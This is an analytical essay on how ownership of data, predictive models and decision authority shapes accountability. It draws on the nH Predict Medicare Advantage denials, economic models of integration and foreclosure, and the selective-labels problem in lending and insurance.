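# Vertical integration of data, models and decision authority in AI deployment

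## Data, models and decision authority: what each owner controls

Vertical integration means that one firm owns successive stages of production. When an organization uses an AI system to make decisions about people, three stages matter: the data the system learns from, the model that turns those data into predictions, and the authority to act on a prediction. One firm may own all three, or several firms may each own a part and deal with one another by contract. This arrangement affects accountability, which means being identifiable as responsible for a decision, having to explain it, and facing consequences if it was wrong. It also affects whether anyone finds and fixes wrong decisions. American health insurance offers some of the best-documented examples, because insurers have bought the makers of the models they use, and reporters and a Senate subcommittee have obtained internal records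 about them.

### One payment decision

In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover people eligible for Medicare, most of them over 65. In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old member of a Medicare Advantage plan in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. A model called nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. STAT reporters Ross and Herman (2023) cite medical notes from that month showing that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Security Health Plan should have paid for more than three weeks of treatment. By then Walter had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people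 with low incomes.

NaviHealth, a company that manages care for insurers, had compiled data on 6 million past patients over years of working with health care providers. It also owned the model, nH Predict, which compared Walter with similar patients in the database by such things as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and produced an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. The decision was whether to keep paying. Security Health Plan had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing home care, and two days before the denial a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria.

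NaviHealth was the developer, the firm that builds a model, and Security Health Plan was the deployer, the firm that uses it on its customers, patients or staff. In practice, NaviHealth also did much of the deployer's work. NaviHealth maintains that the tool guides families and caregivers and plays no part in coverage determinations. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a company spokesperson called the length-of-stay predictions "estimates only," while the company's website advertised the money it saved insurers.

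Decision authority is the power to turn a model's output into an action and to overrule it. Formally, it belongs to doctors. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, records that insurers consistently say only physician reviewers can issue a final denial on medical grounds. But a firm can leave that authority formally in place and still discourage its use. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought NaviHealth in May 2020. NaviHealth's case managers run the model and recommend for or against more care. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, NaviHealth told them in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the model projected, and in 2023 it lowered the target to under 1%. If the model projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay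 101 days in total before the case manager missed the goal. One former case manager, Amber Lynch, said NaviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late. UnitedHealth denies that a performance goal decides coverage, and says the target is one of several measures of staff performance. Even so, a case manager who risks her job by disagreeing with the model will probably disagree less often.

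### What it takes to correct an error

An incorrect payment decision is either a false denial, which refuses a request that should have been approved, or a false approval, which grants one that should have been refused. Correcting the error means detecting it, tracing its cause, reversing the decision, and changing the system so that the error does not recur.

Detecting a wrong decision requires data on what happened afterward. Walter's nursing home had this data in its notes on her condition. NaviHealth had less, and former staff told Ross and Herman that they did not always know how patients fared once payment stopped. False approvals are harder to spot in one respect. A patient who receives an unnecessary week of care has no reason to complain, so the insurer has to look for these cases itself.

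Tracing an error requires access to the model and the records behind it. The 16.6-day estimate for Walter might have been wrong because someone entered a detail incorrectly, because the comparison patients were unlike him, or because an average is a poor guide to one person's recovery. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, was worried about the averaging because the neediest patients lose most when payment follows the typical case. An outsider could not tell which explanation was right, because NaviHealth had not disclosed exactly where its data came from and could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the model's accuracy. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, said she often found the model's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth says it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors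 and patients.

Reversing a decision requires authority, which someone inside or outside the firm may hold. In 2021, NaviHealth employees in at least two states objected to denials for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. The employees had the clinical facts and had recommended more care, but physician reviewers had the authority to refuse it and did. In Walter's case, a judge reversed the denial.

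Preventing a recurrence takes all of this and a reason to act, and the reason is the part most likely to be missing. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps what it does not spend on care. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put the average cost of a skilled nursing facility stay in 2022 at about $14,650, against about $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. These are traditional Medicare's figures, and private insurers negotiate their own rates, but the incentive to favor less expensive care is clear enough. The insurer loses money when it mistakenly approves care and saves money when it mistakenly denies care and nobody contests the denial.

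Tom Scully, who founded NaviHealth and later sold it, told Ross and Herman that a company that denied care inappropriately would only hurt its own reputation. Reputational damage is a real deterrent, but I doubt it is a strong one in this market.

Most people need a nursing home after a fall or a stroke, and the subcommittee's staff point out that they have already chosen their plan by then.

### Three arrangements

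An integrated firm owns the data, the model and the decision, or whichever two of these matter in a given case. UnitedHealth Group became an integrated firm in nursing home care when it bought NaviHealth, because it then owned the insurer that paid for the care, the model that estimated how much care a patient needed, and the database used to make the estimate.

In a separated chain, different firms supply the data, build the model and make the decision. Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, has had a contract with NaviHealth since August 2017. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the contract let NaviHealth use Humana members' health information, with identifying details removed, for its databases and for the decision-support tool that later became nH Predict. Humana supplied data and paid for care, and NaviHealth kept the model.

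In the remaining arrangement, separate firms sign contracts that give them the same incentives. NaviHealth's early sales pitch to insurers offered to manage members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital, with everyone sharing in any savings. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, also has contracts with more than 100 outside entities that take on financial risk for the care of some of its members, and these entities must generally follow the policies of a UnitedHealthcare committee. Such a partner profits when a day of care is denied, much as a subsidiary would. A study that compares only ownership could therefore miss most of what drives the decisions.

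The effect of ownership is hard to see in individual patients' cases, such as Walter's and the later case of Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg. In August 2020, three months after the NaviHealth purchase, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Millam's nursing home stay. An algorithm had predicted a stay of 15 days, but her doctor had told her to keep off the leg for at least six weeks. A judge later ordered full payment. The two cases look much alike from the patient's side, although Walter's insurer had hired an outside firm and Millam's belonged to a group that owned NaviHealth. Former NaviHealth employees describe a difference inside the company, where they say managers began treating the predicted date as a deadline. These accounts come from a handful of people, most of them anonymous, but internal documents on the targets support them.

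Technology firms fit the same scheme. Google is an integrated platform. In January 2025 it built its AI models into the business plans of Workspace, its email and document service, raised the price by $2 a month and gave customers no way to opt out. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) attributes this step to Google's existing vertical integration. OpenAI is an integrated developer when it runs its own chatbot, and the first link of a separated chain when other companies build products on its models.

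Many firms hold several positions in the AI supply chain at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organizations. It describes the supply chain as a network rather than a line because a firm can be a supplier in one relationship and a customer in another, and because user data often flow back to the firms that build the models. The map leaves out private deals, which probably contain the terms on data and liability.

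### Many hands or one owner

When separate parties control the data, the model and the decision, each can easily blame the next. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made this point about computing in 1996. She called it the problem of many hands, because it is hard to say who is responsible for an outcome when many people contribute to it. Dennis Thompson had applied the phrase to public officials in a 1980 article. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) extends Nissenbaum's analysis to machine learning.

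Hopkins and colleagues describe how firms in an AI supply chain can blame each other for a fault. A model supplier updates its model, and a product that depends on the model gets worse. The firm selling the product blames the update, and the supplier blames the way the firm built the model into its product. Few firms keep records that would settle the matter, and the injured person goes from one support desk to the next. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) argues that deployers need enough information from their suppliers to meet their own legal duties, and a channel for reporting faults to whoever is best placed to fix them. Both depend on the supplier's cooperation, so Brown wants regulators to require it.

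Separation can also loosen the rules on who makes decisions. Humana's internal standard called for clinicians to keep decision-making authority when they used the company's AI tools, and the company preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasize this. Its policy for outside contractors used the term "Artificial Intelligence systems" instead. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations took this as a sign that NaviHealth, one of those contractors, may have had more latitude to leave people out of decisions. The difference in wording is weak support for that inference, and the subcommittee's staff acknowledge that their evidence does not show how far Humana used automation to deny care.

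A single owner removes much of this trouble. There is only one firm to name, and it can change the model, the staff instructions and the payment without anyone's permission. It can also quickly see the effects of a change. In early 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee reviewed a model that sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those that needed a human reviewer. In tests, reviews went faster and denials rose. In its minutes, the committee attributed the rise to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed, and it tentatively approved the model.

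The company may have corrected false approvals, as the minutes indicate, or it may have found a faster way to make false denials. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the company held the test results, the case files and the model. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% of requests in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, but its denial rate for all requests, which regulators could see, rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. The subcommittee learned of the larger increase by obtaining the company's data. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that it took a lawsuit to force the company to turn over internal information about nH Predict.

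The responsible firm can be hard to identify even when the companies have a common owner. When NaviHealth phoned Gloria Bent in 2022 with a discharge date for her husband, she had never heard of the company. The couple's policy was with UnitedHealthcare, and the caller did not tell her that an algorithm was involved.

The problem of many hands is only one of four barriers to accountability on Nissenbaum's list. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a University of Texas case study of a radiation therapy machine, gives the others as "bugs," the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Merging the firms in a chain does nothing about these. A NaviHealth supervisor answered complaints about one physician reviewer by telling staff that poor decisions were inevitable at such volume, which is very close to the excuse that all software has bugs. Legal liability is no substitute for accountability.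 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against reducing responsibility to the question of who must pay compensation, and a court can order an insurer to pay for a stay without anyone explaining how the model produced its number.

### The loop from data to new data

Data, model and decision form a loop in which data train the model, the model informs a decision, and the outcome of that decision becomes new data. For example, a model trained on past patients' records estimates that a nursing home patient will stay 16.6 days. The insurer stops paying on the 17th day, the patient goes home or pays for her own care, and someone records how long she stayed. If that record enters the database, the estimate for the next patient like her will partly reflect what an insurer was willing to pay for. NaviHealth says that its database includes Medicare Advantage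 members, whose stays insurers could cut short.

A correction can be made at any point in the loop, but only by someone with access to that point. Walter's nursing home could see the outcome, NaviHealth could change the model, and Security Health Plan could resume payment. The judge who decided her case could order the insurer to pay but had no authority over the database or the model.

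## Why firms combine data, models and decisions, and what theory predicts

Economists have several explanations for why a firm buys its supplier or customer, some in which everyone gains and others in which the buyer gains at the expense of outsiders. UnitedHealth Group's purchase of NaviHealth, which also served UnitedHealth's competitor Humana, could fit almost any of them.

### One markup instead of two

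The simplest explanation for integration is double marginalization. When a developer sells the use of a model to a deployer, and the deployer sells a service built on it, each adds a markup without considering the sales the other loses as a result.

Suppose demand for the service is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold. The developer charges the deployer a fee w per unit, and neither firm has any other costs. The deployer's profit is (P − w)(100 − P), which is highest when P = (100 + w)/2, so the deployer sells (100 − w)/2 units. The developer knows this and chooses w to maximize w(100 − w)/2, which gives a fee of 50. The deployer then charges 75 and sells 25 units. A single owner pays no fee, so it maximizes P(100 − P), charges 50 and sells 50 units.

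| | Separate firms | One owner |
|---|---|---|
| Price to customers | 75 | 50 |
| Units sold | 25 | 50 |
| Developer's profit | 1,250 | |
| Deployer's profit | 625 | |
| Total profit | 1,875 | 2,500 |
| Consumer surplus | 312.50 | 1,250 |

The merger quadruples consumer surplus, which is the gap between what customers would have paid and what they paid. It also raises profit.

However, the firms could get the same result without merging. The developer could drop the per-unit fee and charge a flat 1,700 for access. The deployer would then have no reason to charge more than 50, so it would earn 2,500 and keep 800, up from 625. The developer would also be better off. Insurers' shared-savings contracts work similarly, so the price argument explains coordination between firms better than it explains mergers.

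### What contracts leave open

A better explanation of ownership starts from the fact that nobody can write a complete contract. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. Whoever owns an asset holds the residual rights over it. In their example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies from a printer and then discovers that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

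The two sides can still bargain, and in Grossman and Hart's theory they always reach the efficient outcome once they know what has happened. Ownership matters because it determines how they split the gains. A firm that expects a poor deal later will invest less now in things that a contract can't specify or a court can't verify. So one party should own both assets when its investment matters much more than the other's, and the assets should have separate owners when both investments matter.

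Grossman and Hart tested the idea against an early kind of data asset, the insurance agent's list of clients. An agent who owns the list can move clients to another insurer, but if the insurance company owns it, an agent who leaves can't take the clients along. Agents put in effort that the company can't easily observe, such as handling a claim quickly, and are rewarded when the client renews. The theory therefore implies that agents should own the list where renewals depend on their work. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but about 12% in life insurance, where customers are less likely to switch. This pattern fits the theory, although Grossman and Hart acknowledge a competing explanation based on who pays for advertising.

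Data have many uses that nobody foresees, so residual rights, the rights to decide on uses a contract doesn't cover, matter a great deal. Humana's contract with NaviHealth could hardly have listed every model that someone might later train on Humana members' records. The theory implies that NaviHealth would decide on any use the contract left out, and one of Humana's largest competitors later owned NaviHealth.

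Unlike a printing press, the same data can be used by many parties at once, as *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) points out. Owning data is therefore mostly the power to exclude others or charge them for access. The people the data describe are usually not party to the contract. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Grossman and Hart's theory to consider who might hold the right to decide about unforeseen uses. A firm that holds this right will tend to exploit those uses and ignore the effects on others. If individuals hold it, every new use needs fresh consent, and people tire of being asked. A regulated intermediary could decide for them, but might come to serve its own interests. India has combined the last two approaches. Its data protection act limits consent to a stated purpose, and since November 2026 its rules have provided for consent managers through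 whom people can exercise their right to consent.

Ownership also weakens incentives inside the firm. A parent company can't credibly promise to interfere in a subsidiary only when interference would help, because residual rights are the powers that nobody spelled out. The subsidiary's managers no longer control what happens to their work, so they have less reason to invest in it. For example, a team that wanted to spend a year making a model more accurate for unusual patients would risk having the parent redirect the work.

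Grossman and Hart also assume that a merger does not by itself let the parent observe anything new. A customer could contract with an independent supplier for any audit that a parent can carry out on its subsidiary. Under this assumption, a deployer with good audit rights could see as much as a single owner, which weakens the common argument that a single owner is better placed to correct errors because it can inspect everything. Grossman and Hart allow an exception in a footnote, since the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right itself. AI systems look like a strong case for the exception. A deployer rarely knows in advance which records it will need to explain a failure, so its contract will probably omit some.

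### When it pays to cut off rivals

A merger that removes a markup inside the firm can also worsen the terms for those outside it. An integrated firm often sells its model to companies that compete with its own products, and it can refuse to supply them or give them slower or less reliable service. Economists call this foreclosure. Foreclosure isn't always profitable, because the firm loses a customer for its model whenever a rival gives up.

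Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when the gain exceeds the loss. A single provider runs its own application on its AI model and sells access to independent firms whose applications compete for the same users. It chooses the quality of service that each of them receives, including speed, reliability and access to features. It gives its own application better service than theirs when

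α · m · S · (1 − S + s) > p · ρ · η / q

The left side is the gain from winning users, where α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the AI model, m is the profit margin on the provider's own application, S is that application's market share, and s is the market share of each rival. The right side is the provider's lost revenue from selling access, where p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival is in the market, q is the quality of service that rivals get, and η measures how readily rivals leave when the service gets worse.

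In an illustrative case, the AI model accounts for three-quarters of an application's quality, and the provider has a margin of 0.5 and 40% of users, while each rival has 5%. The left side is then 0.0975. With an access price of 0.15, an even chance that a rival is active, service quality of 0.5 and η at 0.5, the right side is 0.075, so giving rivals worse service is profitable. If rivals can leave more easily and η rises to 0.8, the right side becomes 0.12 and doing so loses money.

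Foreclosure is therefore most likely where the provider's own product is very profitable, access is cheap and rivals can't easily switch providers. Software that routes requests among several companies' models makes switching easier. A provider that earns most of its revenue from selling access also has more to lose from foreclosure. By Besanson's figures, Anthropic earned about 80% of its revenue in April 2026 from business customers and sales of access, so degrading access to help its consumer chatbot would have made little sense. The incentive was stronger in coding tools, where Anthropic's own product competed with its customers' products, though Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic favored its own product.

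Besanson adds a second period, in which rivals have already paid to build on the provider's model and would have to pay again to move. If moving costs enough, the provider's best plan is to treat everyone equally at first and then let the service for rivals deteriorate until they are almost willing to leave. Some firms that foresee this will never enter, even though their products would have been valuable.

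This work identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how firms behave. Besanson's setup has one provider, while the real market has several, and the firm-by-firm estimates rest partly on judgment. A provider may also have a good reason to restrict access, such as a model's dangerous abilities. But foreclosure affects accountability as well as price, because this kind of discrimination is hard for outsiders to see. A hospital or insurer that received a worse version of a model would make more wrong decisions and might blame its own staff for them.

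### Formal and real authority

Buying a company brings the right to decide, but the buyer may lack the knowledge to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one, and a superior with formal authority may investigate as well. She picks the project she prefers if she learns enough, and otherwise approves whatever he recommends, since choosing blindly would probably be worse and their interests partly agree. When she relies on his recommendation, he has real authority without formal authority.

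Superiors lose real authority when they have too many decisions to make or too little time for each. Giving it up deliberately can also make sense, because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to find things out, although he will sometimes choose what suits him. Formal authority can even leave the superior with less information, because a subordinate whose interests are far from hers may keep quiet for fear that she will use what he tells her to overrule him.

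This describes an insurer's physician reviewers rather well. They hold the formal authority to deny care, but a reviewer with too many files to read will tend to sign the recommendation she is given, so real authority passes to whoever prepared it, such as a NaviHealth case manager.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt this model by giving the superior an AI. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability E, at no extra cost. A human employee finds his own favorite option with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort. The firm values its best option at B and the employee's favorite at αB, where α is at most 1. The employee gets b from his favorite and βb from the firm's best option.

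If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. He therefore works until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − E)b. If he has the final say, he works until it equals (1 − βE)b. A more reliable AI reduces his effort in both cases, and Athey and colleagues describe him as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel." He works at least as hard when he has the final say, because his own findings then always count.

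The firm can end up worse off with the better tool. Let B be 100, α be 0.8, b be 1 and the cost of effort be e²/2. With no AI, the employee always finds his favorite option and the firm gets 80. Suppose the firm adds an AI that has the final say and solves half of all cases. The firm would get 90 if the employee kept up his effort, but he halves it and the firm gets 70. The AI has to solve three-quarters of cases before the firm is back to 80. If the employee keeps the final say and β is 0.5, his effort falls only to 0.75 and the firm gets 72.5. In this example the firm should therefore leave the decision with him, even though the AI's option is better for the firm in each case the AI solves. The example unrealistically assumes that the employee always succeeds on his own, but the fall in effort doesn't depend on that.

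In the basic version of this model, the AI either finds the answer or reports that it hasn't. Real models also give confident wrong answers, which the reviewer has to catch. The incentive works in much the same way. If a model is wrong in one file out of five and a careful check takes ten minutes, a reviewer finds an error every 50 minutes on average. If it is wrong in one file out of fifty, each error takes more than eight hours to find. The remaining errors matter just as much to the people they affect, but the reviewer has less reason to spend time looking for them.

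Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm might sensibly choose a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one whose choices the employee dislikes. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, gives Athey's example of a company that wants to stop its managers from hiring people like themselves. An unbiased AI would annoy these managers, and they would read every application so that they could still argue for their favorites. This would restore their effort but not remove their bias. The company could remove the bias by letting the AI overrule them, but it would then lose their effort.

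A firm that owns the model and employs the reviewers can make these trade-offs by adjusting both together, while an independent developer has little reason to sell a worse model to keep its customers' staff alert. But an integrated firm can also use its control to discourage checking, as NaviHealth's length-of-stay targets probably did.

### Learning from use

Firms may also integrate to learn. A data flywheel is a cycle in which use of a product yields data that improve it and so attract more use. How long the resulting lead lasts depends on how quickly the data go stale. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) compared Reddit forums and found that text from a forum about relationships kept its value much longer than text about world news or politics. Records of how patients recover from a broken hip probably age slowly too, which would favor whoever started collecting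 them first.

Some economists expect the flywheel to slow down by itself, because each extra record teaches an algorithm less than the one before. *Competing Bandits* (2020) argues that this holds for an algorithm learning in isolation, but when firms compete for users while they learn, the better algorithm also gathers better data, and a data advantage can grow until one firm has most of the market. In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2020) show that competition can also reduce accuracy, because competing predictors come to specialize in the groups they already serve and get worse on the population as a whole. Either too few or too many competitors can lower the quality that users experience. A person unlike a firm's usual customers could therefore face more errors even in a competitive market.

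*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) combines the flywheel, the markup and the choice of supplier in one economic model. The players are an established developer, a deployer that adapts the developer's AI model into an application, a large group of users, and a rival developer that enters in the second of two periods.

In period 1 the established developer chooses a high or low fee per unit of use and how open to be, meaning how much it publishes that makes its model easier to adapt. The deployer then decides how much effort Q₁ to put into adaptation. Effort determines the application's quality, and usage is proportional to quality. Reaching quality Q₁ costs the deployer cQ₁²/(1 + η₁), where η₁ is the developer's openness and c is a constant.

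In period 2 the rival offers its model at the low fee, and the deployer chooses between them. Its cost of adaptation depends on the choice:

- If it stays, the cost is cQ₂²/[(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]. The term kQ₁ is the flywheel. The more the deployer has used this model, the better it knows how to adapt it, and k measures how strong that effect is.
- If it switches, the cost is cQ₂²/[(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)]. Its experience is useless with the new model, but whatever the first developer published in period 1 still helps.

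In period 2 both developers have reason to be fully open and charge the low fee, so the deployer stays if kQ₁ ≥ η₁. The flywheel here is the deployer's know-how, and the underlying AI model doesn't improve.

The established developer sets its fee and decides how much to publish with this condition in mind. When k is small, keeping the deployer would cost too much, so the developer charges the high fee, publishes everything and lets the deployer leave. When k is intermediate, it still charges the high fee but publishes less, which makes leaving harder. When k is large, it charges the low fee, because heavy use in period 1 keeps the deployer from leaving in period 2.

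If one firm owns both the developer and the deployer, it pays itself no fee and publishes everything. In the main version of the model, it must also use its own AI model in both periods. Effort in period 1 rises because the markup is gone. In period 2, the firm benefits from what it learned but gives up the rival's model, which might have been cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues prove that integration raises total welfare (all firms' profits plus consumer surplus) when k is above some threshold and can lower it when k is below.

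The table applies their formulas to their illustrative values for integration. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, c is 1, and openness can go up to 1.5.

| Strength of learning (k) | Joint profit, separate | Joint profit, one owner | Welfare, separate | Welfare, one owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 154.2 | 70.3 |
| 0.15 | 43.4 | 45.9 | 154.2 | 138.7 |
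| 0.19 | 43.4 | 49.8 | 154.2 | 162.8 |
| 0.25 | 49.5 | 55.7 | 145.4 | 203.4 |

Joint profit is the developer's profit plus the deployer's. In the first three rows, the separate deployer switches to the rival in period 2, so the strength of learning makes no difference to it. With no learning, integration leaves even the merging firms worse off. The row for 0.15 is worrying because the two firms gain from merging and would presumably do it, while users and the excluded rival lose more than the firms gain.

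Much of this harm comes from the assumption that the merged firm must use its own model. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues let it use the rival's model for some share of its operations, which it does whenever that is more profitable. Welfare rises as the allowed share grows. With the same values and no limit on the share, the merged firm would use the rival's model at a k of 0.15, and welfare would be about 173, higher than with separate firms. Just above 0.164, its own model becomes slightly more profitable, so it would use that for everything, and at 0.17 welfare would be only about 150. The firm doesn't count what users and the rival lose when it switches back. Permission to use other suppliers therefore isn't enough to protect users, and a regulator would want to know whether the firm actually uses them.

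The thresholds come from assumed values in a narrow setup, with one deployer, equally capable competing AI models, and no way for anyone to invest in improving them. The strength of learning is also hard to measure in practice, though Xu and colleagues suggest comparing how much work teams with different amounts of experience need for the same new task. Some know-how surely carries over between suppliers' models, and the more that does, the harder it is for the developer to keep its customers.

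### People who are not in the market

Most of these models measure prices, quality and profits. In a typical example, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) study one model provider and two competing deployers to find which policies raise consumer surplus. In their model, policies that increase price competition raise it only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while policies that increase quality competition always do. These results are useful for someone choosing a legal research tool, but Frances Walter neither chose nor bought nH Predict. Her insurer was the customer, so a standard model would count the insurer's surplus as the consumer surplus.

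The other models have the same gap. In Xu and colleagues' model, users benefit from every extra unit of use. In the model of Athey and colleagues, a good choice is one that benefits the firm, so wrongly denying a claim would count as a success if it saved an insurer money and went unchallenged. Better contracts between developer and deployer can't solve the problem either, because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, a contract between two parties can't account for harm to a third party.

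Suppose that in the pricing example, one use in ten produces a wrong decision that costs someone outside the sale 700, an average harm of 70 per use. The separate firms make 25 sales, which create 2,187.50 in profit and consumer surplus and 1,750 in harm, for a net gain of 437.50. The single owner makes 50 sales, which create 3,750 in profit and consumer surplus and 3,500 in harm, for a net gain of 250. The merger now reduces the net gain because its lower price doubles the number of sales, and therefore the number of wrong decisions.

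That calculation assumes a merger would not change the error rate, and there is no good reason to expect that. If the single owner used its access to the data and the model to halve the rate, the total would be 2,000 and the merger would be clearly worthwhile. If it let the rate rise to one in eight, because wrong decisions cost it nothing, the harm would exceed profit and consumer surplus combined.

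## How past decisions become training data

An integrated firm can use its control of data, model and decisions to make fewer errors, but only if it can find the errors in its records. Often it can't, because its own decisions determine which outcomes it can record. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. Labels are selective when they exist only for the cases an earlier decision let through.

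### What a refusal hides

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender accepts 700, of whom 630 repay. It refuses 300, of whom 180 would have repaid, but nobody sees this.

| | Repaid, or would have | Defaulted, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| 700 accepted | 630 | 70 |
| 300 refused | 180 | 120 |

The lender's records contain only the first row. They show the 70 false approvals, which became bad loans, but none of the 180 false denials. Based on these records, the lender appears to decide correctly 90% of the time. The true figure is 75%, because the lender made the right decision for 630 of the accepted applicants and 120 of the refused ones.

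Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss his hearing only if a judge releases him. Let X be the recorded facts about a person, D the decision (1 for acceptance or release) and Y the outcome. A decision-maker needs P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome for anyone with those facts. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that a model trained on the records learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability among those who were accepted or released.

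The two probabilities agree if the decision depended on nothing relevant outside X and the firm accepted at least some people of every kind. Loan officers break the first condition when they turn people down for something missing from the scoring data, such as a court judgment for debt. The applicants they accept are then better risks than refused applicants with identical scoring data. A lender with a fixed cutoff score breaks the second condition because nobody below the cutoff gets a loan.

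*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers have used unrecorded facts, the data may support only a range of answers. In the lending example, the share of all applicants who would repay could be as low as 63%, if nobody in the refused group would have repaid, or as high as 93%, if everybody would. The true share is 81%. The range is as wide as the share of applicants the lender refuses, so collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow it. A lender can therefore run a data flywheel for years and learn very little about the people it refuses.

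Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. Doctors order a definitive test mostly for patients they suspect of having a disease, so a new diagnostic tool judged only on tested patients can look better or worse than it is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 article by Begg and Greenes and finds the same problem in models that predict heart attacks from electrocardiograms.

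Past decisions can hide wrongful approvals as well as wrongful denials. An insurer can establish fraud only by investigating a claim, so its records omit the fraud in claims it paid without investigating. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, argue that insurers who follow the usual practice of investigating only the claims with the highest predicted risk can fail to learn what fraud looks like. They propose picking claims at random with probability proportional to predicted risk, so that a claim scored at 30% is ten times as likely to be investigated as one scored at 3%. In their simulations this method produced the correct model, while the usual practice sometimes didn't.

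### Accepting refused applicants at random

A lender can use chance in the same way by randomly accepting 15 of the 300 applicants it would otherwise refuse. About 9 would repay, which reveals their 60% repayment rate. Each of the 15 represents 20 of the 300, so the lender can correctly estimate that 630 + 9 × 20 = 810 of all 1,000 applicants would have repaid.

If 9 of the 15 borrowers repay, the true repayment rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 84%, so the lender would need to repeat the test on many batches of applicants.

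The test also costs money. If a repaid loan earns 200 and a default loses 600, lending is profitable only when more than 75% of borrowers repay. The lender was therefore right to refuse a group that repays at 60% if it couldn't tell which members were likely to repay. Fifteen test loans to this group lose 1,800 on average, about 2% of the 84,000 that the 700 ordinary loans earn. The lender can recover this loss by finding good risks within the refused group. If 100 of the 300 refused applicants have short credit histories and 90 of those 100 would repay, accepting them would add 12,000 in profit for every 1,000 applicants.

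Few lenders have published the results of approving loans at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 small loans to customers in Spain at random. Of these, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved as usual. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because even if all 18,047 rejected applicants in the data had defaulted, the rate for accepted and rejected applicants together would have been only 58%. The random sample must therefore have come from a riskier mix of people than the rest.

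The random loans let Kozodoi and colleagues check cheaper remedies that most earlier studies could test only on accepted customers. One is to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid and add the guesses to the training data, but this improved the scoring model only modestly. Guessing was more useful for evaluating models. Their evaluation method draws a random outcome for each rejected applicant, with probabilities based on an older model's scores, then measures accuracy on all applicants and averages over many repetitions. They estimate that using this method to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%.

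Random acceptance can also show that a rule is too strict. Managers at a large South African lender, which charged 200% a year, suspected that their branch staff were turning away good customers. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) tested this with the lender. Loan officers sorted their rejections into hopeless and marginal cases, and a computer then randomly selected some of the marginal ones for them to approve. The extra loans appeared to be profitable, though less so than ordinary ones. Six to twelve months later, applicants selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry, but they also reported more stress and depression.

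When instructed to approve a loan, the loan officers did so only 53% of the time. Management had told them to always comply, but their pay gave them a reason to avoid risk. So even a firm that owns the data, the scoring model and the branches needs its staff's cooperation to run such a test. The lender merged into a bank holding company before it could apply the results.

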